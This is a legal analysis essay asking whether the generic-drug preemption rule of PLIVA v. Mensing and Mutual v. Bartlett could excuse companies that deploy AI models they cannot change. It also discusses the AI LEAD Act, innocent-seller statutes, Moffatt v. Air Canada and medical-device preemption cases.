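# Generic drug preemption in PLIVA v. Mensing as a model for AI deployer liability

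## What the Supreme Court decided about generic drug makers

Generic drugs are copies of brand-name medicines, and in the United States a patient harmed by one usually cannot recover damages from its maker. The U.S. Supreme Court established that rule in *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011) and *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). In both, the Court reasoned that federal law forbade the generic maker to change its label or its drug, so state law could not make it pay for failing to change them. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model may also be unable to change that model. Should the law excuse that company too, and if so, who pays the injured person?

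A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which others build products. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A deployer is a company that uses a model, usually someone else's, in a product or service. For example, an insurer that runs a claims assistant on a rented model is a deployer. Like a generic drug maker, a deployer lacks control over what it sells. But the Court's reasoning depended throughout on the fact that federal law constrained the generic makers.

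### Preemption and the two kinds of claim

Most American injury law is state law. But under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption.

Congress sometimes writes a clause into a statute saying that it displaces state law, which is called express preemption. The federal pesticide statute has one. On June 25, 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Court held 7–2 that this clause bars suits over a missing cancer warning when the Environmental Protection Agency has registered the pesticide and approved its label without one (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert (2026) reads the opinion as applying to other products covered by similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

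Congress has written no such clause for prescription drugs, so their makers have to argue that preemption is implied. The generic drug cases were decided on impossibility preemption, which applies where a party cannot obey both federal and state law. Monsanto also made this argument, alongside the one based on the express clause. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup® Federal Preemption*, an article from before the ruling, traced the impossibility argument directly to *Mensing* and *Bartlett*. Courts also recognize obstacle preemption, which applies where a party could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate Congress's goals. The makers in *Mensing* did not rely on obstacle preemption.

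The injured patients brought failure-to-warn claims, which allege that a product's warnings were inadequate, and design-defect claims, which allege that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous.

### The 1984 bargain

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug has had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective and that its label is accurate and adequate. This takes years of clinical trials and an application that typically runs to thousands of pages. Generic drug makers originally faced the same rules. In 1984, Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, which let a generic maker rely on the brand-name drug's approval. The generic maker must show that its product has the same active ingredients, strength, dosage form and route of administration, that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent, and that its label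 is the same.

Generics became cheap to bring to market, and their use grew. They made up 19 percent of drugs sold in the country in 1984 and 75 percent of prescriptions dispensed in 2009, according to figures in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's *Mensing* dissent. State law also helped, since every state has some form of law allowing pharmacists to substitute a generic for the brand name on a prescription, and some states require the substitution in certain circumstances.

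In exchange for the shortcut, the generic maker must keep its label identical to the brand-name label, both before and after approval. This requirement is called the duty of sameness. The brand-name maker is responsible for the accuracy and adequacy of its label, while the generic maker is responsible for making sure its own label matches.

### The brand-name case: *Wyeth v. Levine*

Two years before *Mensing*, the Court decided a patient's suit against a brand-name drug maker, Wyeth. Faegre Baker Daniels' law firm bulletin *Supreme Court Decides Wyeth v. Levine* reports that the patient, Levine, argued that the label on Wyeth's drug Phenergan should have told clinicians to give it by intravenous drip rather than by "IV push", a direct injection into the vein. A jury awarded her damages. Wyeth argued that it could not both strengthen the label as state law required and obey the FDA.

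In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defense because of a single FDA regulation, "changes being effected". A drug maker normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label, but this regulation lets it add or strengthen a warning immediately and file the paperwork at the same time. Wyeth could therefore have strengthened its warning without waiting for approval. It could have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have reversed the change afterwards, but it offered none. The vote was 6–3, according to *Wyeth v. Levine*, a bulletin from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

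### *Mensing*: a label the maker could not change

Metoclopramide speeds food through the digestive system. The FDA approved it in 1980 under the brand name Reglan, and generic versions followed five years later. Long-term use can cause tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies cited by the U.S. Supreme Court found it in up to 29 percent of patients who took the drug for several years. In 1985 the label began to warn that the disorder might develop, and the package insert said that treatment beyond 12 weeks had not been evaluated. The brand-name maker did not obtain a line saying that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks until 2004. In 2009 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind.

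Doctors prescribed Reglan to Gladys Mensing in 2001 and to Julie Demahy in 2002, and pharmacists gave both women the generic version. Both took it as directed for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia. Each sued the generic makers for failure to warn, Mensing under Minnesota law and Demahy under Louisiana law. Two federal appeals courts held that the suits could go ahead, but the Supreme Court reversed both decisions.

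Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began by comparing state and federal law. Both states require a drug maker that knows or should know of a danger to label its product in a way that makes it reasonably safe. Nobody disputed that, if the women's allegations were true, state law required a stronger label. But federal law required the generic label to match Reglan's. The plaintiffs answered that the makers still had ways to issue a warning.

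The plaintiffs first pointed to the regulation that had defeated Wyeth's preemption defense. The FDA told the Court that a generic maker may use it only to match an updated brand-name label or to follow the agency's instructions. The plaintiffs also suggested "Dear Doctor" letters, which drug companies send to physicians about new risks. The FDA classes these letters as labeling, so one with substantial new warnings would have departed from the approved label. A letter from the generic makers alone would also have wrongly implied that their drug differed from the brand. The Court deferred to the agency on both points, under a precedent that made an agency's reading of its own regulations controlling unless plainly erroneous or inconsistent with them. But it did not accept the government's argument against preemption.

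The remaining option was to ask the FDA for help. According to the FDA, a generic maker that learned of a safety problem had to propose a stronger label to the agency, and if the agency agreed, it would work with the brand-name maker on new text for both products. The generic makers denied that this duty existed and said there was no evidence that any generic company had ever acted on it. The Court assumed the duty existed and still found preemption, because state law required a safer label and asking the FDA for one would not have met that requirement. Whether a request would have led to a safer label depended on later decisions by the FDA and the brand-name maker, a sequence Thomas compared to the children's game Mouse Trap.

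Thomas then stated the test, which is whether a company can "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". Wyeth could, but the generic makers could not. He reasoned that if possible help from others counted, courts would find hardly any conflict between federal and state law, because one can always imagine the FDA rewriting its regulations or Congress amending the statute. The holding is narrower than the test and covers a party that cannot meet its state duty without the federal government's special permission and assistance, which depend on an agency's judgment. Thomas conceded that in other cases it may be hard to tell whether a party can act independently enough.

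The vote was 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined all of the majority opinion except one passage, in which the other four justices argued from the wording of the Supremacy Clause that courts should not strain to reconcile federal with state law. The majority admitted that the outcome "makes little sense" from the plaintiffs' perspective, since their suits would have survived if their pharmacists had given them Reglan. It added that Congress and the FDA could change the rules.

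Sotomayor, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, agreed that generic makers could neither strengthen the label alone nor send the letters, but she objected to how little they had to prove. Preemption is a defense, so the defendant must prove it, and the Court had always called impossibility a demanding defense. A maker that never asked the FDA for a stronger label has shown only that it might have been unable to comply. Sotomayor would have let a generic maker win if the FDA had refused its proposal, if the agency had not yet answered when the patient was injured, or, possibly, if the agency had already weighed the same evidence and left the label unchanged. Courts would decide these questions of fact case by case.

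She also did not think *Wyeth* supported the new test. The FDA can reject a brand-name maker's label change, so Wyeth ultimately needed the agency's agreement too, and the Court had still required clear evidence that the FDA would have refused. Wyeth's power to change its label on its own was enough to defeat its preemption defense, but the Court did not hold that the defense fails only when a maker has that power. She answered the fear that plaintiffs would next invoke imaginary acts of Congress by noting that a maker that asks the FDA for a new label is using existing law, not trying to change it.

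The majority answered in a footnote. Thomas read *Wyeth* as a case about what the maker could do independently. Federal law had let that maker comply with state law, and the chance of a later refusal did not amount to a conflict. For the generic makers the conflict already existed, and only a hypothetical act by somebody else could remove it. Thomas called this a "possibility of possibility" and held that it did not defeat preemption. Nobody knew what the FDA and the brand-name maker would have done if asked, and the majority in effect made the patient bear that uncertainty, where Sotomayor would have put it on the company that never asked. She also foresaw uncompensated patients and weaker safety monitoring.

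### *Bartlett*: a drug the maker could not redesign

*Mensing* concerned only claims about warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* frames the question in *Bartlett* as whether a person harmed by a generic drug could win on some other legal theory.

In December 2004 Karen Bartlett received a prescription for the painkiller Clinoril for a sore shoulder, and her pharmacist dispensed sulindac, a generic version made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. Drugs of this class, which includes ibuprofen, cause toxic epidermal necrolysis in a very small number of patients. The disease kills the skin and mucous membranes, and it left 60 to 65 percent of Bartlett's body surface burned, deteriorated or open. She spent months in a medically induced coma, underwent 12 eye operations and is nearly blind. The label warned of severe skin reactions and deaths without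 naming the disease, though the package insert listed it. In 2005, after her injury, the FDA recommended a more explicit warning for the whole class.

Her failure-to-warn claim ended before trial because her doctor admitted that he had read neither the label nor the insert. The design-defect claim went to a jury, which awarded her over $21 million. The federal appeals court upheld the award. It distinguished *Mensing* on the ground that a seller can always obey both federal and state law by leaving the market, which became known as the stop-selling argument.

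The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, again 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion reasoned that Mutual could have met its state-law duty only by changing the drug's label. New Hampshire holds a manufacturer strictly liable, even if it was not careless, when a product's danger outweighs its utility. Its courts look mainly at how useful the product is, whether the maker could have reduced the danger without significantly harming effectiveness or raising cost, and whether the product carried an effective warning. A drug's usefulness and danger both come from its chemistry, which Mutual could not alter. Federal law required the same active ingredient as in Clinoril, and sulindac is a single molecule, so Mutual could not have redesigned it even if the law had allowed it. That left the warning, which a generic maker may not change under *Mensing*. Mutual therefore could not meet the state's duty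 to sell a reasonably safe product without breaking federal law.

Alito found support in the trial record. The jurors had seen both the old label and the revised one, and the judge had told them to find no defect if an effective warning was present. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. The judge had asked the jury to decide first, without regard to the label, whether sulindac was unreasonably dangerous, and only then whether the label cured the danger. He had also told counsel that this was not a failure-to-warn case.

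Sotomayor's larger argument was that New Hampshire's damages rule did not order Mutual to rewrite anything. It gave the company a reason to change the product if it could, and otherwise a choice between withdrawing the drug and compensating the people it injured. In her view, an incentive to do something that federal law forbids is not a command to do it. The majority replied that a company that breaches a common-law duty breaks the law just as much as one that violates a statute. That reply works only if New Hampshire did impose a duty to improve the label. Sotomayor thought the Court read New Hampshire law too narrowly, and *The Demise of Drug Design Litigation*, a law review essay, reaches the same conclusion.

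Alito rejected the stop-selling argument because it would undo every finding of impossibility the Court had made, including the one in *Mensing*. In each case, the defendant could have avoided the conflict by ceasing to act. He borrowed an example from an older case about avocados. If federal orders banned the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and California shut out those with less than 8 percent, a grower could obey both by growing something else, yet the Court had treated this as a plain case of impossibility. For the same reason, he refused to count paying damages as a way of complying. He said the reasoning holds "at least" where a state imposes liability by balancing a product's harms and benefits in light of its labeling, and he distinguished a state law that directly prohibits the sale.

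Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, wrote a shorter dissent. He reasoned that it was not literally impossible for Mutual to comply with both state and federal law, since it could stop doing business in New Hampshire or pay damages there. Obstacle preemption would still apply if pressure to make that choice obstructed a federal purpose, and Breyer accepted that it might. But he saw no convincing evidence that losing this drug in one state, or paying damages for it there, would seriously harm the federal scheme. He gave the FDA's contrary view no special weight because the agency had changed its position from case to case and had stated it only in court briefs.

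In footnote 1, the majority left open whether a true absolute-liability law could ever make it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. Under absolute liability, a seller pays for injuries merely to spread their cost, even if it breached no duty. New Hampshire's strict liability is different because it still requires a breach. There is a serious argument that an absolute-liability law could not create an impossibility, because it would require the seller to pay money but not to change the product, so federal law would not forbid anything the state required.

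In footnote 4 of Bartlett, the Court left open whether federal law preempts state design-defect claims that parallel the federal misbranding statute. That statute bars the sale of any drug, even an approved one, that is dangerous to health when patients use it as the label directs. The parties and the government appeared to agree that the ban applies only where liability rests on new and scientifically significant information that the FDA did not have, and nobody had asked the jury to decide whether the case met that condition.

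### The rule since 2013

In November 2013 the FDA proposed labeling rules that would have removed the difference between brand-name and generic makers in warning cases, but the effort failed. Courts have continued to apply *Mensing* as written. The defense lawyer Alexander (2023) describes a case under New Jersey law in which the plaintiffs argued that a generic maker should have sent Dear Doctor letters. The brand-name company had sent none, so the court held that any letter from the generic maker would have violated the duty of sameness.

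Most criticism of the two decisions has focused on the unequal treatment of patients who took the same drug under different names. Lars Noah (2025), in *Flaws in the Preemption Defense to Liability Claims Against Generic Drug Manufacturers*, argues that critics missed a more basic problem, which is that the defense grew out of misconceptions about tort doctrine, FDA rules and how the two interact. He considers the case for keeping the defense against strict liability claims flimsy. Noah goes further than Sotomayor did in *Mensing*, where she accepted the majority's account of what a generic maker may do on its own and disputed only the conclusions drawn from it. His argument has not changed the law, but if the defense rests on a misreading of drug regulation, as he argues, it offers little guidance for other industries.

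## The argument for excusing deployers who cannot change the model

Noah's criticism is about drug law, but *Mensing* and *Bartlett* reflect a broader intuition that a company should not have to pay for failing to make a change it had no power to make. Suppose a health insurer rents a foundation model to run its claims assistant. The assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy excludes a treatment, and she delays it and gets worse. The insurer did not train the model and cannot inspect its weights or retrain it. On this argument, she should sue the developer if the fault lies in how the model was trained.

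No published work appears to apply *Mensing* or *Bartlett* to AI deployers at any length, so anyone making this argument has to base it on the opinions themselves. Some authors have used related parts of drug and device law.

### Generic drugs and medical devices in writing on AI

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares generic drugs with AI models, but it excludes companies that use a model unchanged. It covers companies that modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset) or by building software around it that alters what it can do. The paper suggests that such a company could have to show before deployment that the modified model still meets safety benchmarks like the original's, just as a generic maker must prove equivalence. It also draws on the European and British rules for approved medicines,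 under which a company can make minor changes by notifying the regulator but needs approval for major ones.

This is the reverse of *Mensing*, which excused the generic maker because it had to keep its label the same. Under the proposal, the company has to prove sameness because it was free to change the model. Even if Congress adopted the proposal, deployers probably would not get a *Mensing* defense, because a company that must keep a model as safe as the original may still make it safer. The duty of sameness stopped generic makers from even strengthening a warning.

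*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) discusses preemption through medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most product liability claims over high-risk devices that the FDA has rigorously reviewed before sale. Sharkey would extend this bar to AI-enabled devices if the FDA had already weighed the risk in question, but would let claims proceed if its review was light or new evidence of danger had emerged. The defendant's ability to change the product does not matter under this approach. A general-purpose model that reached the market without a rigorous federal review would get no protection.

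### How the parts match

| Drug cases | AI | Close | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name maker | Developer | Designs and tests the product and can change it | A brand-name maker loses sales to generics, while a developer usually earns money from deployers |
| Generic maker | Deployer | Sells something it did not design | A generic maker manufactures its own copies, while a deployer usually rents access and adds its own instructions and data |
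| Molecule | Model weights and the behavior trained into them | A deployer that rents access cannot rewrite the weights | A deployer that downloads the weights can, and some developers offer fine-tuning |
| Label | The developer's statements about the model's limits | The developer knows most about them | A deployer can usually add warnings of its own |
| Pharmacist | The person who chooses the product, such as a purchasing manager | The injured person often has no say | A pharmacist substitutes an equivalent drug, while a manager chooses among models that behave differently |
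| Duty of sameness | The developer's contract and technical limits on access | Both prevent changes | Federal law imposes the duty, while a deployer agrees to the contract |

The last row is the loosest match and matters most. A deployer whose contract forbids it from changing the model faces no conflict between federal and state law, so *Mensing* currently gives it no defense. It would need an excuse from state tort law or a new statute.

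The commercial relationship also differs. Federal law gives brand-name makers enhanced patent protection and market exclusivity in exchange for going through full approval (Behrens and Appel, 2024), and a generic maker competes with them once that protection ends. A deployer is normally the developer's customer, so it looks less like a rival manufacturer and more like a shop selling someone else's goods. This helps the deployer's case, because the law already treats shops more leniently than manufacturers.

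More than two companies may also be involved. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry group BSA, describes chains in which one company develops a model, another builds it into an application and a third uses the application in its business. BSA wants the law to match each company's duties to its role, and its members have an interest in the outcome, but the description is useful. If the insurer bought a finished claims assistant, it has a stronger case for being excused than the company that designed the assistant around the model.

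A rule that depended on control would therefore need a way to measure it. Williams and colleagues consider one criterion, whether the downstream company controls the model's weights. This is fairly easy to check and identifies companies that may be better able to reduce risks. But it would miss companies that modify a model through the developer's online service, and it could seem to penalize open models. If liability depended on this criterion, a deployer could lower its legal risk by choosing a model it cannot inspect or repair.

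### The case for an excuse

The main argument is that liability can make a product safer only if the company that pays can reduce the danger. According to Sharkey, judges expanded product liability over the years partly by asking which party could prevent the harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". If a model's training has left it prone to inventing policy exclusions, that party is probably the developer. Making the insurer pay would raise the price of its service without correcting the model, unless the insurer could pressure the developer.

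Placing the burden on the deployer alone might even backfire. In Fast Company Middle East, a researcher describes a game-theoretic model, built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, of a general-purpose AI developer and a company that builds an application on its work. When safety rules apply only to the application company, that company does more to make the product safe, but the developer may do less, and the product can end up no safer. The model concerns regulation, though liability could have a similar effect. The model does not support excusing deployers completely. The researcher concludes that looking for the single best-placed company is a mistake, because a rule aimed at one company changes what the others do.

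The developer also knows more about the model because it has the test results and knows how it trained the model. A downstream company may have only partial knowledge and limited access, which Williams and colleagues point out makes it hard to identify risks or fix them. They cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, so a company can make a model more dangerous without realizing it. But developers are unlikely to foresee every modification their customers make. A deployer that never asked for the test results is also in much the same position as the generic makers in Sotomayor's dissent, who had never asked the FDA for a stronger label.

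The insurer could have stopped using the model, but that alone should not make it liable. *Bartlett* rejected the stop-selling argument because it would defeat every impossibility defense. Likewise, any deployer can switch a model off, so if that were enough to make it liable, inability to change the model would never excuse anyone.

This answer is weaker outside preemption law. Justice Alito was protecting an existing federal defense from becoming meaningless, and deployers have no such defense. Ordinary tort law often allows liability to drive a product off the market if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The insurer could also switch to another model and keep its claims assistant, whereas Mutual could not sell sulindac with a different active ingredient.

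Some developers already take on the risk by contract. IDx-DR, software that looks for an eye disease called diabetic retinopathy, was the first autonomous AI diagnostic device the FDA authorized. Sharkey notes that its maker carries malpractice insurance and indemnifies the physicians who use it, covering their losses if a patient sues. The company evidently thought it could bear that risk for a narrow diagnostic tool. A developer whose model serves thousands of different businesses may be less willing to do so, and Williams and colleagues observe that an indemnity clause can just as easily protect the developer at the deployer's expense.

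### Innocent sellers

Ordinary tort law has a version of this excuse. Traditionally, a person injured by a defective product could sue every company in the chain of sale, including a shop that sold it in a sealed box and could not have discovered the defect. Many states have since passed "innocent seller" statutes, which vary but commonly excuse a seller that neither made nor altered the product and did not know about the defect. The seller usually loses this protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and it generally remains liable for its own carelessness.

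This is a better model for deployers than *Mensing* because it does not require a conflict with federal law, and it makes the excuse depend on whether the injured person can recover from someone else. Gladys Mensing could not recover from the generic makers, whether or not she could recover from anyone else.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product, has a related rule. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), injured people can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. They can also sue other parties when the manufacturer is outside the EU or cannot be identified.

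Only some deployers resemble a shop, though. A company that resells access to a chatbot under its own name comes close. The insurer uses the model to do its own work rather than selling it to customers, and it decides which questions the assistant may answer and whether an employee checks the answers. These statutes also may not apply to software. American law has traditionally classed software as a service, as Sharkey notes, although recent court decisions have treated some features of apps as products.

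### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* would create something close to an innocent-seller rule for AI. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. They could also sue over a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

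A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing a system, or if it made a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces a risk does not count, so the insurer could add a safety filter without taking on the developer's liability. Using a system as the developer intended is neither modification nor misuse.

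If the developer is a party to the suit and can pay, the court must grant a request for dismissal from a deployer that has done neither of these things. But if the developer cannot be made to pay, for example because it is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer could then try to recover that money and its legal costs from the developer, but it would get little from a bankrupt company. To make such cases rarer, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. It would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to limit liability unreasonably.

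The bill therefore settles who pays when the company that supplied the product is excused, which *Mensing* left to Congress and the FDA. But a deployer's protection under the bill does not depend on whether it could have changed the model. A company that has the weights and could retrain a faulty model, but leaves it alone, gets the same protection as one that only rents access. A company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service is most likely protected too, because the developer has authorized the change. If that fine-tuning accidentally weakened the safeguards, an injured customer might have to show that the model was already defective when the developer released it, perhaps because its safeguards were so easy to weaken. The bill also has no provision for a deployer that is merely careless, such as an insurer that uses the model as intended but never checks its answers.

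State law might fill that gap. The dismissal rule covers only suits brought under the bill. The U.S. Senate text preempts state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly allows states to provide stronger protections. A customer whose federal claim against the insurer failed could probably still sue the insurer for negligence under state law. In *Mensing*, by contrast, federal law preempted the state claims.

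The bill has made little progress. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it as "Introduced", and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Newer proposals divide responsibility differently. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

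## The argument that deployers stay liable

The AI LEAD Act would protect many deployers by statute. Without it, a deployer that wants to use the generic makers' defense has to identify a federal law that stops it from doing what state law requires, and most deployers probably cannot. PLIVA was able to print a stronger warning, but federal law prohibited it from doing so. By contrast, the insurer with the faulty claims assistant cannot retrain the model because it does not have the weights, and no federal safety rule prohibits retraining.

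### Legal and practical inability

In *Mensing*, Justice Thomas asked whether a company could independently do "under federal law" what state law required of it. The Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, but it gives no such priority to technical barriers, high costs or a developer's terms of service.

Contracts often prevent deployers from fixing a model. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the technology lawyer Lena Kempe suggests that AI companies prohibit clients from modifying their models or using them for high-risk purposes such as mental health, employment or finance, and make clients cover the AI company's losses from lawsuits over such uses. A deployer that signs these terms gives up control in exchange for access, but the person it later injures did not agree to them. If a contractual ban on modifying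 the model could defeat that person's claim, companies would have a reason to put one in every supply contract.

Federal law can stop a deployer from altering a model's weights, but only because the developer, a private company, has not consented. Computer-crime law forbids the deployer to break into the developer's servers and change the weights, and copyright law may forbid it to modify licensed software without permission. A deployer could argue that this is impossibility on a very literal reading of Thomas's test, but the holding in *Mensing* concerned permission from the federal government that depended on an agency's judgment. State law also rarely requires a deployer to alter the weights. It usually requires reasonable care, which a deployer can take in other ways.

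No general federal rule appears to forbid deployers to alter a model or its warnings. In September 2024, Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* described a "transition period" in which lawmakers had yet to enact advance safety rules for AI, and in January 2026 Kempe wrote that Washington was pulling back on AI regulation. Rules for particular industries are more likely to create a conflict. The FDA, for example, regulates some medical software as a device, and the maker may need the agency's approval to change it. But Sharkey describes FDA guidance that lets a maker get a plan for future modifications approved in advance. A maker whose approved plan covers a safety fix could hardly claim that federal law prevented it.

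Voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord of September 2026, do not create a conflict with state law. A company does not violate a federal prohibition merely by breaking a voluntary promise, so it can still obey state law. Developers' promises also do not bind the companies that use their models. In a medical device case, one court similarly found that FDA guidance had no preemptive effect because it only made suggestions and did not require any particular warning.

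### What a deployer can change

The second objection is that deployers can do a great deal without changing the model's weights. A deployer usually writes the instructions the model receives with every question. It can also filter the answers, supply the model with reliable documents, add warnings, have employees check risky cases, limit the product's uses, or choose another model. The insurer could have the assistant quote the policy instead of paraphrasing it, and send any question about an excluded treatment to an employee.

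The generic makers had no comparable options. Federal law even stopped them from writing to doctors about a new risk. The insurer is free to add a warning, so it looks more like Wyeth, which lost its preemption defense.

These measures may not work well. A model can ignore an instruction, and a filter can miss a wrong answer that sounds plausible. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that people who supervise an AI system usually do not know how it can malfunction and tend to trust its decisions too much. She also warns that a human reviewer can shield the company that built an unsafe system from liability. An employee who approves hundreds of answers a day may therefore add little safety, and a court should not assume that the insurer was careful just because it employed such a reviewer.

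But this is a reason to examine what the deployer did rather than excuse it in advance. Negligence law requires only reasonable care. If the insurer tested the assistant, restricted it sensibly and still could not have prevented the error, it has a good defense under ordinary state law. A jury would weigh its inability to retrain the model along with the other facts. Under *Mensing*, that inability would end the case before anyone considered what else the insurer could have done.

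The deployer may also know more about how people will use the finished product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The majority reasoned that the maker of a product will often be better placed than the maker of a part to warn about the combination. If the claims assistant is the product and the rented model is a part, this supports keeping the insurer liable. Sharkey instead compares the AI system to the turbine and downstream users to those who added the asbestos, so the system's maker may have to warn. But the insurer knows that customers ask about coverage before they decide on treatment, and a developer with thousands of business customers may not, so the insurer seems better placed to warn about the danger in that particular use.

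A deployer lost on these grounds in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but its answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

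The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case is weak authority for an American court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on written evidence. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show whether another company built it. The airline also did not argue that it was unable to correct the answer, and one of its representatives had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

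### When the developer has already supplied the fix

Even generic drug makers can face a suit, known as a failure-to-update claim, if they ignore a correction they are free to adopt. Eleanor Fulgenzi took generic metoclopramide, the drug in *Mensing*. The brand-name maker had strengthened its label in 2004, but PLIVA had not updated its own. According to Justia's *Fulgenzi v. PLIVA, Inc* (2013), the federal appeals court reasoned that PLIVA could have obeyed both federal and state law, because federal law required it to copy the new label.

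PLIVA's breach of the duty of sameness mattered only because it defeated the preemption defense. According to Courthouse News, Judge Boggs explained that a jury need not know about the federal duty. The jury would decide whether the old warning was inadequate and whether leaving out the new one had caused the injury. The claim was also narrow. Bexis (2013), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, notes that Fulgenzi could not introduce evidence of any warning other than the one PLIVA had failed to copy. He also points to a conflicting decision from another federal appeals court, although that decision set no precedent.

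Boranian (2015), on the same blog, reports that the trial court nevertheless ruled against Fulgenzi in October 2015, after her case returned to it. Boranian presents the ruling as a reminder that these plaintiffs must still prove causation.

An insurer that deploys a model could make PLIVA's mistake. It might keep using an old version for a year after the developer releases one that no longer invents policy exclusions. Or it might never tell its customers or staff about the developer's warning that the model is unreliable on insurance questions. It could not blame either failure on a lack of control over the model. Its customer would also have an easier case than Fulgenzi, because she would face no preemption defense and could point to any precaution the insurer should have taken.

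Updating a model is harder than copying a label because a new version may correct one error and introduce others. A careful deployer will therefore test it first. A few weeks' delay for testing might be reasonable, but a year's delay with no testing would be hard to defend.

### What could create a real shield

Congress could give deployers much stronger protection by writing an express preemption clause like the one for medical devices, which bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court based its decision in *Riegel* on that clause, treating the FDA's full premarket approval of a device as federal requirements that a state injury suit may not add to.

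In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the nearly identical clause for pesticides. Monsanto had to use Roundup's approved label or risk civil and criminal penalties, so a state-law duty to warn of cancer would have added to the federal requirement. The Court said in a footnote that it did not need to consider Monsanto's impossibility argument. *Durnell* therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the impossibility defense from *Mensing*.

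A company that is free to add a warning loses its preemption defense under *Mensing*, but it may keep that defense under an express clause like the one in *Durnell*. The plaintiff's side disputed whether Monsanto needed the agency's approval to add a cancer warning. In another footnote, the Court said it thought Monsanto did, but that the answer would not matter. Even if Monsanto could have added the warning by itself, the agency had not required it, so a state requirement to add it would still go beyond federal law.

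The law professor Michael Herz argues in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* that the decision turned on one provision of one statute and leaves plaintiffs free to sue on theories other than failure to warn. The decision therefore does not give approved products general immunity. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented even from that narrow result. She saw the agency's approval as a judgment that the label was adequate, not a requirement to use only that label, and thought a court could later find that judgment mistaken.

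In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana applied the device clause to a product that had not gone through full premarket approval. The plaintiff in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.*, Katelyn Dickson, has diabetes and used Dexcom's G6, a skin patch that measures blood glucose and sounds an alert when the level is dangerously low. She alleged that it failed to alert her and that she crashed her car. The FDA had authorized the G6 through its "de novo" process, which covers new types of device that carry low to moderate risk and have no close equivalent on the market. The judge held that this process had still produced binding federal requirements, because the FDA had written detailed rules for the design, testing and labeling of this type of device, and that the clause therefore barred her design claim.

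The judge gave the plaintiff another chance to show that new information should have led Dexcom to change its warnings. She pointed to studies of injury and malfunction reports, but in September 2024 the court dismissed the claim for good in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (2024). It found no procedure that would have let Dexcom change the label on its own. It also found that the studies showed no new or more frequent danger, partly because they did not account for how many people used the device.

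*Dickson* matters for AI because software that uses AI can also reach the market by the de novo route. But it is one trial court's decision, and *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?* (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2024) notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on preemption for de novo devices. Dexcom was the manufacturer, and the court did not decide whether a doctor or clinic that recommends such a device gets any protection.

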